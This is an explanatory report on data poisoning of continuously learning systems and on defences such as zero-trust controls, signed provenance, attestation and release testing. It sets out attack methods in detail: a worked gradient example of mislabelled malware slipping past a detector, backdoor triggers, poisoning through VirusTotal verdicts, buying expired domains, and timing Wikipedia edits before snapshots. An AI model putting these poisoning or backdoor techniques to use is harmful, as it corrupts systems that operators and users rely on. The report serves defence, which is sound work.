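# Zero Trust and Anomaly Detection as Defences Against Poisoning of Continuously Learning Systems

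## What is a continuously learning system, and how can its data be poisoned?

A machine learning model is a set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the model gives good answers on a set of examples. In the simplest case, training then stops, and nothing users send to the deployed model changes its parameters. Most of today's AI systems are static in this sense, according to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). In a continuously learning system, by contrast, the operator keeps updating the model after deployment, using newly arrived data. The sequence of new examples it learns from is its training stream.

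A continuously learning system often trains on a stream of data from strangers, and anyone who can influence that stream can influence the model. Stream poisoning means adding or altering examples in the stream so that the model learns what an attacker wants. Two of the defences against it come from network security. Zero-trust architecture does not grant trust to a user, device or service based on its location or past access. Anomaly-based intrusion detection raises an alarm when activity or data differ from a learned model of what is normal.

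An operator can prevent stream poisoning by freezing the model, but a frozen model becomes less accurate as concept drift occurs. Concept drift is the ordinary change, over time, in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Malicious software, or malware, drifts quickly because its developers rewrite it to add functions and escape detection. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, ran 400 experiments on malware classifiers that they never retrained, retrained at fixed intervals, or retrained only when a statistical test signalled drift. Both kinds of retraining gave much better accuracy than no retraining.

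### Forms of continuous learning

The fastest form of continuous learning updates the model after every example. At the other extreme, the model stays fixed between scheduled retraining runs, a pattern that *When to Retrain* (2026) calls common in production. Many systems combine the two. Industrial recommendation systems, for example, generally train on large batches first and then on a live stream of user behaviour, as *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes.

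Researchers use the term continual learning for a more ambitious form, in which a model learns new tasks or categories while keeping its old skills. The usual difficulty is forgetting, where training on new data overwrites what the model learned earlier. A common remedy is a replay memory, a small store of old examples that the operator mixes with new ones. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes continual learning from retraining by persistence, in that continual learning accumulates knowledge instead of replacing it.

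An operator who rebuilds the model from a stored data set can remove poison by deleting the bad examples and rebuilding it again. If the model is instead updated incrementally, the bad examples have already changed its parameters, and the operator has to restore a version saved before the attack, if there is one. Replay can make this worse. Tim and Simi D (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, argue that a poisoned example in the replay memory reinforces its effect on the model at every update.

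Very large systems learn this way in 2026. The Chinese video company Kuaishou chooses live-stream advertisements with a model that trains continually on logs of what users watch, click and buy. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *TAGR* that its audience is more than 400 million people a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model Composer on users' reactions to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours.

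The running example from here on is a third system, a security company's malware detector that learns from programs sent in by customers, partner firms and anonymous members of the public. The company extracts features from each file, such as the system functions it calls, and labels it malicious or benign. Every night it adds the day's labelled files to the training set and retrains the detector. There are too many files to label by hand. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. The paper poisons a pipeline of this kind with malicious files labelled benign.

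### How one example moves a model

The standard rule for learning from a stream is online gradient descent. The model has parameters w. At step t an example arrives with features x and correct label y, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly the model did on it. The rule is:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ))

In words, the new parameters equal the old ones minus the learning rate η times the gradient of the loss on the new example. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the model slightly more likely to predict the label that came with the example, even if that label is false. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies this rule with an extra term that keeps the parameters small.

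Take their example of a loss, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), with y = +1 for malicious and y = −1 for benign. Working out the gradient turns the rule into

new w = old w + η y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

Suppose one feature of the malware detector equals 1 when a program encrypts the user's documents and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of 2. A file with this feature and no other scores 2, which the logistic formula converts into an 88% probability of being malicious. An attacker then gets such a file into the stream with the label "benign". At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls from 2 to 1.56 and the probability to 83%. Four more copies of the file lower the probability to 76%, 68%, 60% and then 53%. The sixth copy lowers it to 46%, and the detector lets the file through.

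Learning rates are usually much lower than 0.5, and at 0.01 the same change takes nearly 300 copies. Correctly labelled examples of document-encrypting malware would also pull the weight back up in the meantime. Still, poisoning can take little effort, because the fraction in the formula is largest, and moves the model furthest, when the model is confident and the label contradicts it. The weights of all other features don't change, and a file without the encryption feature gets the same score as before, so a test of overall accuracy might show very little.

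Under the logistic loss, a single example can move the model by at most the learning rate times the length of x. This limit grows with the feature values, so an attacker who could make them as large as they liked could wreck the model with one example. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore assume that the learner forces every feature into a fixed range before learning from it, and their attacks work within that range.

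### Four routes into the model

The easiest route for poisoning is an open channel, where outsiders can submit data. For malware, the channel is often VirusTotal, a website that runs any uploaded file through more than 70 commercial antivirus engines and keeps a copy. Many researchers and companies build training sets from its verdicts. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues exploited this by hiding a tiny piece of known malware, which never runs, in a folder of a harmless Android app. On average, about 20 engines then flagged the app. The tools that extract features for machine learning ignore that folder, so a detector trained on the result is given the features of an ordinary app with the label "malicious".

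An experiment on live products suggests that vendors do learn from what strangers upload. In *MalFusion* (2024), Shaila G and Faloutsos scrambled the text strings inside malware for small networked devices. In one set of tests, the number of engines that detected the malware fell from about 25 to 3, then rose to 21 within two weeks. They then put the same scrambled strings into a harmless program, and engines began to flag it as malware. Their harmless files were all variants of one 41-line sorting program, so the result is weak evidence of how often the trick would work on real software. It also does not show whether the vendors retrained a model or only added the strings to a blacklist.

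Authorised contributors can still poison the data after the channel is closed to the public. A partner firm in the nightly feed may turn malicious, or someone may steal its password and submit files in its name. Tim and Simi D point out that an attacker may also get hold of a networked sensor, which then sends false measurements from a genuine address. Attackers can also buy identities. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes forums that routinely sell accounts and internet addresses, and attributes the forums' growth largely to the limits that websites put on each user's activity.

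An intruder can also skip the submission process and change the data or labels in storage. MITRE ATLAS, a non-profit's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a near miss from 2020. The facial recognition company Clearview AI had set up its code repository so that anyone could register an account. An outside researcher who did so found working passwords and the keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. Nobody is known to have tampered with the videos, but an attacker with write access to training data could have taught the model mistakes of the attacker's choosing.

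Finally, an attacker can alter the model update instead of the data, for example by replacing the new parameters on their way from the training computer to the product. In federated learning, many parties train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server, so by design every participant can alter the updates it sends. An altered model may show few signs of tampering. In a 2023 demonstration, also in the MITRE catalogue, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to return one false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public store of models.

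### What attackers want and what they can do

Some attackers want to make the detector useless by causing general errors, so that it misses malware everywhere or raises so many false alarms that customers switch it off. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. Lan and colleagues found a milder effect when they poisoned 1% of the training set for Android malware detectors, which lost 15% of their performance at low false-positive rates (when set to flag very few harmless apps).

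Attacks that cause errors only on chosen inputs need less poisoned data and are harder to notice. For example, a software company might want the detector to flag a rival's app as malicious but otherwise work normally. Lan and colleagues needed only 0.015% of the training data for this, which is at most six files given their collection of 40,000 apps. Nelson and colleagues had also developed an earlier attack of this kind, which kept particular emails from reaching their recipient.

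A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The poisoned model gives the right answer y on an ordinary input x, but gives the attacker's answer y* when the trigger is added to x. In the malware detector, the trigger might be a short string that makes any file pass as benign. The company will probably find general errors when it tests the new model on a fixed set of files, but it will not find the backdoor unless one of those files happens to contain the string.

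What attackers can do depends on their access. An outsider can only add examples, while an intruder in the database can also alter or delete legitimate ones. Lan and colleagues distinguish clean-label attacks, which change only features, from label-flip attacks, which change only labels, and dirty-label attacks, which change both. Wang and Chaudhuri note that, under the update formula, reversing the sign of every feature has exactly the same effect on the model as reversing the label, so a trustworthy labeller is not enough to stop an attacker who can change the features freely. Attackers have less freedom with real files, because a modified program must still be a valid program.

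An attacker's power also depends on what they know. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm, its settings, any defences, and the entire stream in order, including examples that have yet to arrive. This attacker may change at most K examples. Someone submitting files to a real system knows at best what has arrived so far, so these attacks show the worst that K changes might do and overstate what most real attackers could manage.

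The extra knowledge helps the attacker because the order of examples in a stream matters. Attacks that took account of the order did more damage than an older method that ignored it. When the aim was to damage only the final model, and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks changed examples near the end of the stream, because later learning had no time to undo their effect. When the aim was to damage every version of the model along the way, which is what matters for a detector in daily use, the attacks mostly changed early examples, and the learner was harder to damage. The experiments used simple linear classifiers and streams of 400 examples, so the general pattern is a better guide to large modern systems than the exact figures are.

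### Attempts on real systems

Attackers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports that a message is not spam. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly submit huge numbers of these reports on their own spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how much these attempts changed the filter, so the account is good evidence that attackers attempt stream poisoning, but not that it works.

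The MITRE catalogue lists a 2020 case closer to the running example. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a surge of files on VirusTotal from one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data and demands money to release it. Somebody had used an automatic rewriting tool to turn a single original into many variants, all with the same compilation time. Some of the variants could not run but were still counted as members of the family. The culprit is unknown, and the traces don't show whether they were trying to poison a system or only experimenting.

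Two defences against such poisoning are zero-trust architecture and anomaly-based intrusion detection. Zero-trust architecture checks who is sending each example or model update and whether they are allowed to, while anomaly-based intrusion detection checks whether the activity, the example or the update looks normal.

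## What does zero trust require of data sources and model updates?

Organisations traditionally protected their networks at the edge, with a firewall to keep strangers out. Anyone logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of machines and data, so this approach does little against an attacker who is already there. For example, someone who steals one engineer's password at the security company might move from the engineer's laptop to a file server and then to the training data. Security specialists call this lateral movement.

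Zero trust grew out of attempts to stop relying on the network boundary for security. The US Department of Defense worked on a strategy called "black core", which secured individual transactions instead of the boundary. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting a device because of its place on the network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research company Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-207, recounts this history and gives what is now the standard description of the approach.

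They define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request, on a network that an attacker may already have entered. Each decision should grant the least privilege that the task needs, so a program that only has to add files should not be able to read or delete them. The document sets out seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource.
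2. All communication needs the same protection, even inside the organisation's own network.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least privilege that will do.
4. A dynamic policy determines access, using the requester's identity, the state of their software and device, and sometimes their behaviour or the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and trusts none of them inherently.
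6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) come before access, and the organisation may repeat them during a session.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its security.

Rose and colleagues present the tenets as an ideal and expected most organisations to keep combining zero trust with perimeter defences. Organisations that want working examples to copy can find them in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which describes systems from a project with 24 collaborators.

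### From request to decision

A zero-trust system has a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out.

Suppose a partner firm's upload program wants to add files to the security company's training store. An enforcement point in front of the store receives the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the engine approves, the administrator issues a temporary credential and instructs the enforcement point to open a connection. The administrator can close the connection later, for example when the session times out or a security alert comes in. These instructions travel over a separate channel, the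 control plane, so someone who can send files has no direct route to the components that evaluate the request.

The area beyond the last enforcement point is an implicit trust zone. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport boarding area, where passengers mix freely after the security checkpoint and everyone counts as screened. The checkpoint can't control what people do afterwards, so the zone should be as small as possible, with the enforcement point close to the resource.

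If the malware pipeline had only one checkpoint, at the upload page, its implicit trust zone would include feature extraction, labelling, storage, training and release. An attacker who took over the labelling program could then change the training data without passing another check. Enforcement points in front of each stage would shrink the zone but could not eliminate it, because the training procedure learns from whatever examples reach it.

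The decision point is also a target. An administrator who can edit the policy rules can let anything in, so Rose and colleagues want the organisation to log and audit every rule change. An attacker could also flood the decision point with traffic until it stops working. In a learning system, that would cut off new examples, and the detector would gradually fall behind new malware.

### The trust algorithm

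The policy engine makes decisions using a procedure called the trust algorithm. The algorithm uses the request, the requester's identity and privileges, the state of the requesting device, the resource's access requirements, and threat intelligence (reports of current attacks and malware).

A criteria-based algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition on a fixed list, such as a valid password and an up-to-date operating system. A score-based algorithm combines the evidence into a confidence level and compares it with a threshold. Rose and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest one that fits their description is a weighted sum,

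S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where each v is the value of one piece of evidence and each w is the weight that the organisation gives it.

Suppose the security company gives login credentials a weight of 0.4, the device 0.2, threat intelligence 0.1 and past behaviour 0.3, and requires a score above 0.7 to add files. A partner's account logs in correctly (value 1) from a device in an unknown state (0.5), and no threat report mentions it (1), but it sends twenty times its usual number of files (0.1). The score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.63, so the engine refuses the upload. The account could still read its own earlier results if the threshold for reading were 0.5.

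A weakness of scoring is that good evidence of one kind can make up for bad evidence of another. With these weights, an attacker who had the right password, a healthy device and no threat reports would get in even with almost no credit for past behaviour. The company could prevent this by combining the two methods, requiring every request to meet a few conditions and scoring the remaining evidence.

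Trust algorithms also differ in whether they use the requester's history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request alone, which is faster, while a contextual algorithm also considers the requester's recent activity. In an example from Rose and colleagues, an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day, and a contextual algorithm may raise an alert if that number suddenly passes 100. A singular algorithm would evaluate each request separately, and each would fall within the employee's role.

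The contextual kind is already a form of anomaly detection, though it models the behaviour of an account rather than the content of the data. Rose and colleagues prefer it where the infrastructure allows. They also warn that any new policy will at first refuse some legitimate requests, so the organisation needs a period of tuning.

### Applying the rules to a learning system

Campbell's *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) points out that SP 800-207 does not mention trained models or the provenance of training data. Some of its concepts still apply directly to both. NIST's "subjects" include applications and other non-human requesters, and its privileges distinguish reading from writing. A partner's upload program is therefore a subject, the training store is a resource, and adding a batch of examples is a request to write to it.

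The rest is a proposal. Campbell gives data sets, models and training pipelines identities of their own and puts separate enforcement points at data ingestion, training, the model registry (the store of finished models) and deployment. Promoting a new model from the registry to the product then needs its own permission, however many checks its training data have passed. For the malware detector, least privilege might look like this:

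| Identity | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's upload program | Add files to quarantine | Read, change or delete stored files |
| Labelling service | Attach a signed label to a file in quarantine | Move the file into the training store |
| Data approver | Admit a checked batch to the training store | Edit files or labels |
| Training job | Read one approved version of the store and write one candidate model | Change the data or release the candidate |
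| Release manager | Promote a tested candidate | Train a model or change the test files |

These rules work best for requesters that the company knows. According to Rose and colleagues, the tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, not to anonymous members of the public. An organisation can impose some rules on registered customers, such as password requirements, but it has little control over their devices. The malware feed contains files from all of these groups. For anonymous uploads, the company can verify only the identity of its own intake service, which is no evidence of who made the file or why.

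Partner firms fall in between. The security company could ask them to install a software agent that reports each device's state, or let them upload through a web portal, which needs no installation but provides much less information about the device. Rose and colleagues describe both designs and consider the portal more flexible for collaboration between organisations.

### Official guidance on training data

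*AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its first recommendation is to use reliable sources and track provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed them. The agencies want operators to keep this record in a cryptographically signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but not alter old ones.

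The usual building block is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. An operator can build an append-only ledger by including the hash of each entry in the next:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, recordₜ)

Here H is the hash function. A record might state that a partner added a file with the label "malicious" at 21:04. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. An intruder with full control of the ledger could recalculate them all, so the operator also signs the latest hash with a key kept elsewhere, or gives a copy of that hash to someone else.

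Rehashing a very large data set every night can take too long. Campbell suggests a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes each file, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Updating that final hash after a change to one file among a million takes about 20 further hash calculations.

The NSA guidance also recommends a digital signature on the original data and another on each revision, from the person who made it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A changed item should be stored as a new entry, with the change documented, and should not overwrite the old one. If an analyst's account turns out to be compromised, the company can then find every label that the account changed.

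Hashes also protect data that an operator downloads. Some public collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and put poisoned content there. The NSA guidance estimates that an effective attack of this kind can cost as little as $60. If the list includes a hash of each file, anyone who downloads the files can discard those that have changed.

The agencies recommend that the computers run in a zero-trust environment with secure enclaves, which are areas that the hardware isolates from a machine's other software. They do not specify where the enforcement points should go. They also recommend that the operator verify the training database's certificate at the start of a training run. If the check fails, the operator should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. In the malware example, the previous night's detector would stay in service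 until the audit was finished.

The most demanding requirement for a continuously learning system is to verify and validate the model again whenever it takes in new data or user feedback. The feedback also needs the same security as the original training data. A company that retrains nightly can repeat these tests, and so can Cursor, which tests each new version of Composer before release. An operator who updates the model after every example cannot run a full set of tests each time, but could let a private copy learn from the stream and release a tested version at intervals.

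In advice on AI supply chains co-signed by the NSA and agencies from six other countries, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cautions that a hash shows only whether data have changed since the source published them, so data poisoned earlier will still pass the check. It also recommends giving extra attention to performance testing for models that learn continuously and protecting the reference data used in those tests, since poisoned reference data would make the comparison worthless. The March 2026 revision of the Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) added advice to quarantine and test AI data before using them internally.

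US guidance on zero trust has also grown, but separately from the guidance on AI data. In January the NSA (2026) released two phases of implementation guidelines for organisations seeking to reach the Pentagon's target level of zero trust. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) arranges 152 activities into five phases, and Help Net Security's *Where NSA zero trust guidance aligns with enterprise reality* (2026) counts 36 in Phase One and 41 in Phase Two. In May the NSA (2026) opened a web page for the series, with further phases to come. Campbell objects that these guidelines, like SP 800-207, do not treat data sets and models as separate things to verify. An operator therefore has to combine official advice on networks with official advice on AI data, and rely on unofficial proposals for what neither covers.

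### Checks on a new model

Controls on data cannot protect the model if an attacker can replace it after training. To guard against this, the build system hashes the finished model and signs the hash with a private key, preferably stored in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key without revealing it. The product checks the signature before it loads the model. Campbell wants this check at every load, along with a check that nobody has revoked the key. The altered language model that Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face would have failed the signature check if users had checked it against the original developer's key.

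Campbell also proposes two scores for auditors. The Dataset Authenticity Index divides a data set into n segments and measures the share that still match their signed hashes:

DAI = (1/n) × [V(D₁, H₁) + … + V(Dₙ, Hₙ)]

V equals 1 if segment D matches hash H and 0 otherwise, so one altered segment in 10,000 lowers the index to 0.9999. The Model Integrity Score multiplies three such results, for the model's parameters, its architecture and the list of cryptographic components that protect it, so it falls to 0 if any check fails. These scores detect tampering after signing. If an approved account submits a file that is already poisoned, the file matches its own hash, so a thoroughly poisoned data set can still score 1.

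A signature also doesn't show how the model was trained. Attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which software a device or process is running. When the training job starts, the hardware hashes the job's software and signs the result with a key built into the chip. A verifier compares this hash with that of the approved software before giving the job access to any data. If the pipeline also records hashes of the training data and the resulting model, an auditor can trace a released detector to the versions of the code and training set that produced it.

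Separation of duties means that no person or program can put a change into the product alone. If the training job could approve its own output, an attacker who took over the job would also control the release. The job therefore writes a candidate to the registry, and someone with different credentials promotes it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a registry that lists the specific versions the organisation has verified, tested and approved.

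Testing new versions before deployment became official advice in April 2024, when the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) called for a full evaluation of their accuracy, performance and security. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because it can stay high despite a targeted attack. A Microsoft blog post on protecting AI pipelines warns that an attacker can also taint the test data so that the model passes. It recommends using test sets from two sources, recording a hash of each, reporting results separately for subgroups of the data, and blocking release if the results vary too much.

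Even good tests miss some faults, so many software companies release a new version to a small share of customers first. They compare its behaviour with the old version's and extend the release if nothing goes wrong. The NSA advised operators in 2024 to keep a human involved as a failsafe and to prepare automated rollback so that they can return quickly to the last known good state.

Rollback is harder for a continuously learning system than for ordinary software. If the operator restores last week's detector without also restoring or cleaning the training data, the next nightly run will retrain it on the same poisoned files. The operator also needs a saved version from before the poisoning began. A company that keeps only the last 30 nightly versions has no clean one left if a backdoor entered the model 60 nights ago. An old model also still carries a valid signature, so an attacker could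 reinstall one with a known blind spot unless the product checks that the release manager has approved that version for current use.

### Campbell's architecture and Microsoft's

Campbell organises the controls into layers for data, the model supply chain, the pipeline and inference (the use of the finished model). The architecture is vendor-neutral and focuses mainly on evidence, listing what an auditor should be able to inspect at each layer. The minimum for data is an inventory with sources, a hash taken at ingestion and a list of who has access. Campbell worries that many organisations could not produce even this, because they do not know which models and data sets they have.

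The paper illustrates the design with an imaginary military threat-detection system, similar to the malware detector, and reports no deployment or measurement of how well the controls work. The figures for delay are also planning assumptions. Campbell expects signing or verifying an item to take from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, checking 560,000 files one after another would take about an hour and a half. A nightly pipeline could have time for that, or avoid it by using one signature for a whole batch.

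Microsoft's advice covers each stage of the pipeline and recommends its own products at most of them, which makes the advice easier for its customers to follow but less neutral. Both designs include signatures, provenance, isolated training and controlled promotion, for which Microsoft's rule is "no signature, no deploy".

Campbell and Microsoft differ most on poisoned data. Campbell's controls against poisoning check who sent the data and whether anyone has altered them. Microsoft recommends these checks too, but would also isolate outside data and test their content for poisoning, which could catch bad data from an authentic source. However, it also suggests using drift alerts to start retraining automatically. If poisoned data caused the alert, automatic retraining would speed up the attack, unless the new model still had to pass the release checks.

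Microsoft has since made zero trust for AI a product line. Its *New tools and guidance*, from March 2026, extends the approach from data ingestion and training to deployment, but is mostly about AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf. In June, Microsoft (2026) added automated checks for AI to its assessment tool and added workshop material on secure software development.

### One nightly batch

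Suppose a partner firm sends the security company 2,000 files one evening, with its own verdict on each. If the security company followed the official guidance and adopted the stricter proposals, it might handle them as follows.

The partner's upload program presents a certificate to the enforcement point. The check fails if the certificate has expired, if the company has revoked it, or if threat intelligence indicates that someone has broken into the partner's network. The policy engine then compares the number of files with the account's history. The partner usually sends about 1,500 files, so a batch of 2,000 passes, but a batch of 40,000 would go on hold until an employee had called the partner. The batch comes with a signed list of file hashes. The enforcement point recalculates the hash of every file, and the company rejects any file altered in transit because its hash no longer matches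 the list.

The accepted files go into quarantine on machines with no connection to the training store. Automated tests check for files that cannot run and for large groups of near-copies. The odd ransomware variants that McAfee researchers noticed in 2020 might have failed these tests. The labelling service examines each file and compares its result with the partner's verdict. If the two differ, an analyst decides and signs the label. If the partner has deliberately labelled a malicious file as benign and the labelling service also judges it benign, the file passes.

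A data approver, who can't edit files or labels, now admits the batch to the training store. The approval fails if any file lacks a source, a hash or a signed label, or if a label has changed since it was signed. Every file gets a new entry in the ledger.

At midnight the training job starts and attests its software. If an intruder has modified the training code, the hash does not match the approved one and the job gets no data. The job then verifies the certificate of the training database. If this check fails, the run stops, an audit starts and yesterday's detector stays in place. Otherwise the job trains on a fixed version of the store, records that version's hash, and writes a signed candidate model to the registry.

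The test system first verifies the hashes of its test files and stops if any have changed. It then runs the candidate on two test sets from separate sources and reports the results for each type of malware. Suppose overall detection stays at 98% but ransomware detection drops from 98% to 91%. The candidate fails, and an analyst uses the ledger to look for new files that have ransomware features but are labelled "benign".

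If the candidate passes, the release manager signs it for release to 1% of customers. Their computers reject the model if the signature is invalid or the version is not the one the manager approved. The company compares the alarms on these computers with those from the old detector and stops the release if, for example, the new one flags a popular accounting program. Otherwise, every customer has the new detector by the next evening.

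Three weeks later, the partner reports that an intruder has been using its account since the day before the batch. The company goes back to the last detector from before that date and uses the ledger to find every file the account has sent since. It removes those files from the training store, retrains the detector, and repeats the same tests before releasing it.

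## How much poisoning does checking the source prevent?

How much checking the source helps depends on how the poisoned data enters the system. In the nightly batch example, every check worked as designed, but the detector still learned from an intruder's files for three weeks. The certificate was valid because the intruder was using a real partner's account, and the hashes matched because nobody had altered the files after the intruder sent them.

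Source checks help most against an intruder who tampers with stored data. If the intruder changes a label without the labelling service's signing key, the label no longer matches its signature and the company can reject the file. An intruder who has the key can sign false labels that pass every signature check. For example, a signing key kept in Clearview AI's open code repository would have given no protection, because anyone could have copied it.

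Signatures also stop an attacker from swapping the finished model for another, as long as the product checks them. They do not help if the company has signed a model that learned from poisoned data. In federated learning, a signature identifies who sent an update but does not show whether the update is harmful.

Zero trust limits the damage authorised contributors can do, but doesn't prevent it. According to Rose and colleagues, an attacker must first take over an existing account or device, and can then reach only what that account may use. A thief with the partner's upload account can't relabel old files or release a model. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes the theft harder, though Rose and colleagues expect attackers to trick people out of the codes too. But a thief or a malicious employee with an upload account can still add poisoned training data.

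A contextual trust algorithm may detect unusual behaviour from the account, but an attacker can keep to the account's usual volume. If the company takes in 560,000 files a night, the partner's usual 2,000 are 0.36% of them, about 24 times the share that Lan and colleagues needed to make a detector flag one chosen app.

The open channel stays open. The company can verify that an anonymous file came through its own upload page, and very little else.

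### Authentic data can be false

A signature shows who sent data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true or harmless. The NSA guidance on AI data includes the same warning about content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help establish where a file came from, but they alone don't show whether its content is true.

The attack that Lan and colleagues carried out through VirusTotal would leave a flawless provenance record, because someone did upload the app, the antivirus engines did flag it, and nobody altered the file or the verdicts afterwards.

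It is hard to say how much poisoning a complete zero-trust architecture would stop. The NSA guidance recommends one for AI data but gives no measurements, and Campbell's proposal is untested. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the effectiveness of zero trust might become apparent with more deployments, and that measures of its success were still needed. None of these documents isolates its effect on poisoning. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the same learning system with and without the zero-trust checks. They could start with the 19 example systems that NIST built with its collaborators.

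There is better evidence on individual checks, especially hashes. Much of it comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), which examined two ways an outsider could get chosen content into large public data sets. A hash check completely stops one of them but has no effect on the other.

### Buying expired web addresses

An attacker can buy expired web addresses that appear on a public list and replace the content there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because later users download something the publisher never saw. The researchers studied image collections that pair each web address with a caption, so the attacker controls the image but not the caption.

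The researchers looked up every domain in ten such collections in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, would have cost about $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller collection of faces. Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because some domains had expired while its makers spent nearly a year gathering the images.

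These shares matter only if people still download the images and if so little poison has an effect. To test the first condition, the researchers bought six expired domains from each collection and logged the requests. In six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, though they sent back only error messages. To test the second, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended. In a second experiment, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

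Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the collections for signs that somebody had already done this. They found none.

If the publisher hashed each image before the attack, discarding every image that no longer matches its hash prevents all split-view poisoning. It also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. One collection from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched the original, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

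A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider perceptual hashing a real defence.

Hashes also protect only people who check them. Two of the older collections already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. After the researchers warned the publishers, those of six collections added image hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most widely used download tool. Three collections released after the first version of the researchers' paper still had no hashes.

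Exact hashes would have much smaller drawbacks for the malware company's files than for a list of live web pages. The company stores its own copy of each file on arrival, and nobody has a legitimate reason to alter a stored program.

### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Many language models learn from Wikipedia, usually from official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot program copies it. Volunteers may undo the edit within the hour, but it stays in the snapshot.

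The timing is predictable. In 2022, when the researchers studied the process, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in order of their identification numbers, at much the same speed each time, and the whole job took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore estimate when the program would reach an article:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

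Here t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, t₀′ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is the time at which the previous one reached the article. Wikipedia publishes the start times but not t′, which anyone can estimate from which edits made it into the previous snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour, on average, of when the snapshot copies the article. About 32% of the reversals they studied took longer than an hour.

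An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia page shortly before it is copied into the snapshot, because volunteers have time to respond to an earlier edit and the copy misses a later one. With the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot. This estimate comes from 18 months of edit history and involved no changes to Wikipedia.

The NSA guidance describes the 6.5% as the most that an attacker could poison. In the original calculation, it is a cautious estimate for an attacker who faces no other obstacle. Carlini and colleagues think that limits on editing speed and IP address bans would probably keep a real attacker below it when trying to poison the whole encyclopedia. But an attacker targeting only a few articles could do better by editing each one repeatedly. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates for individual editions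 ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%.

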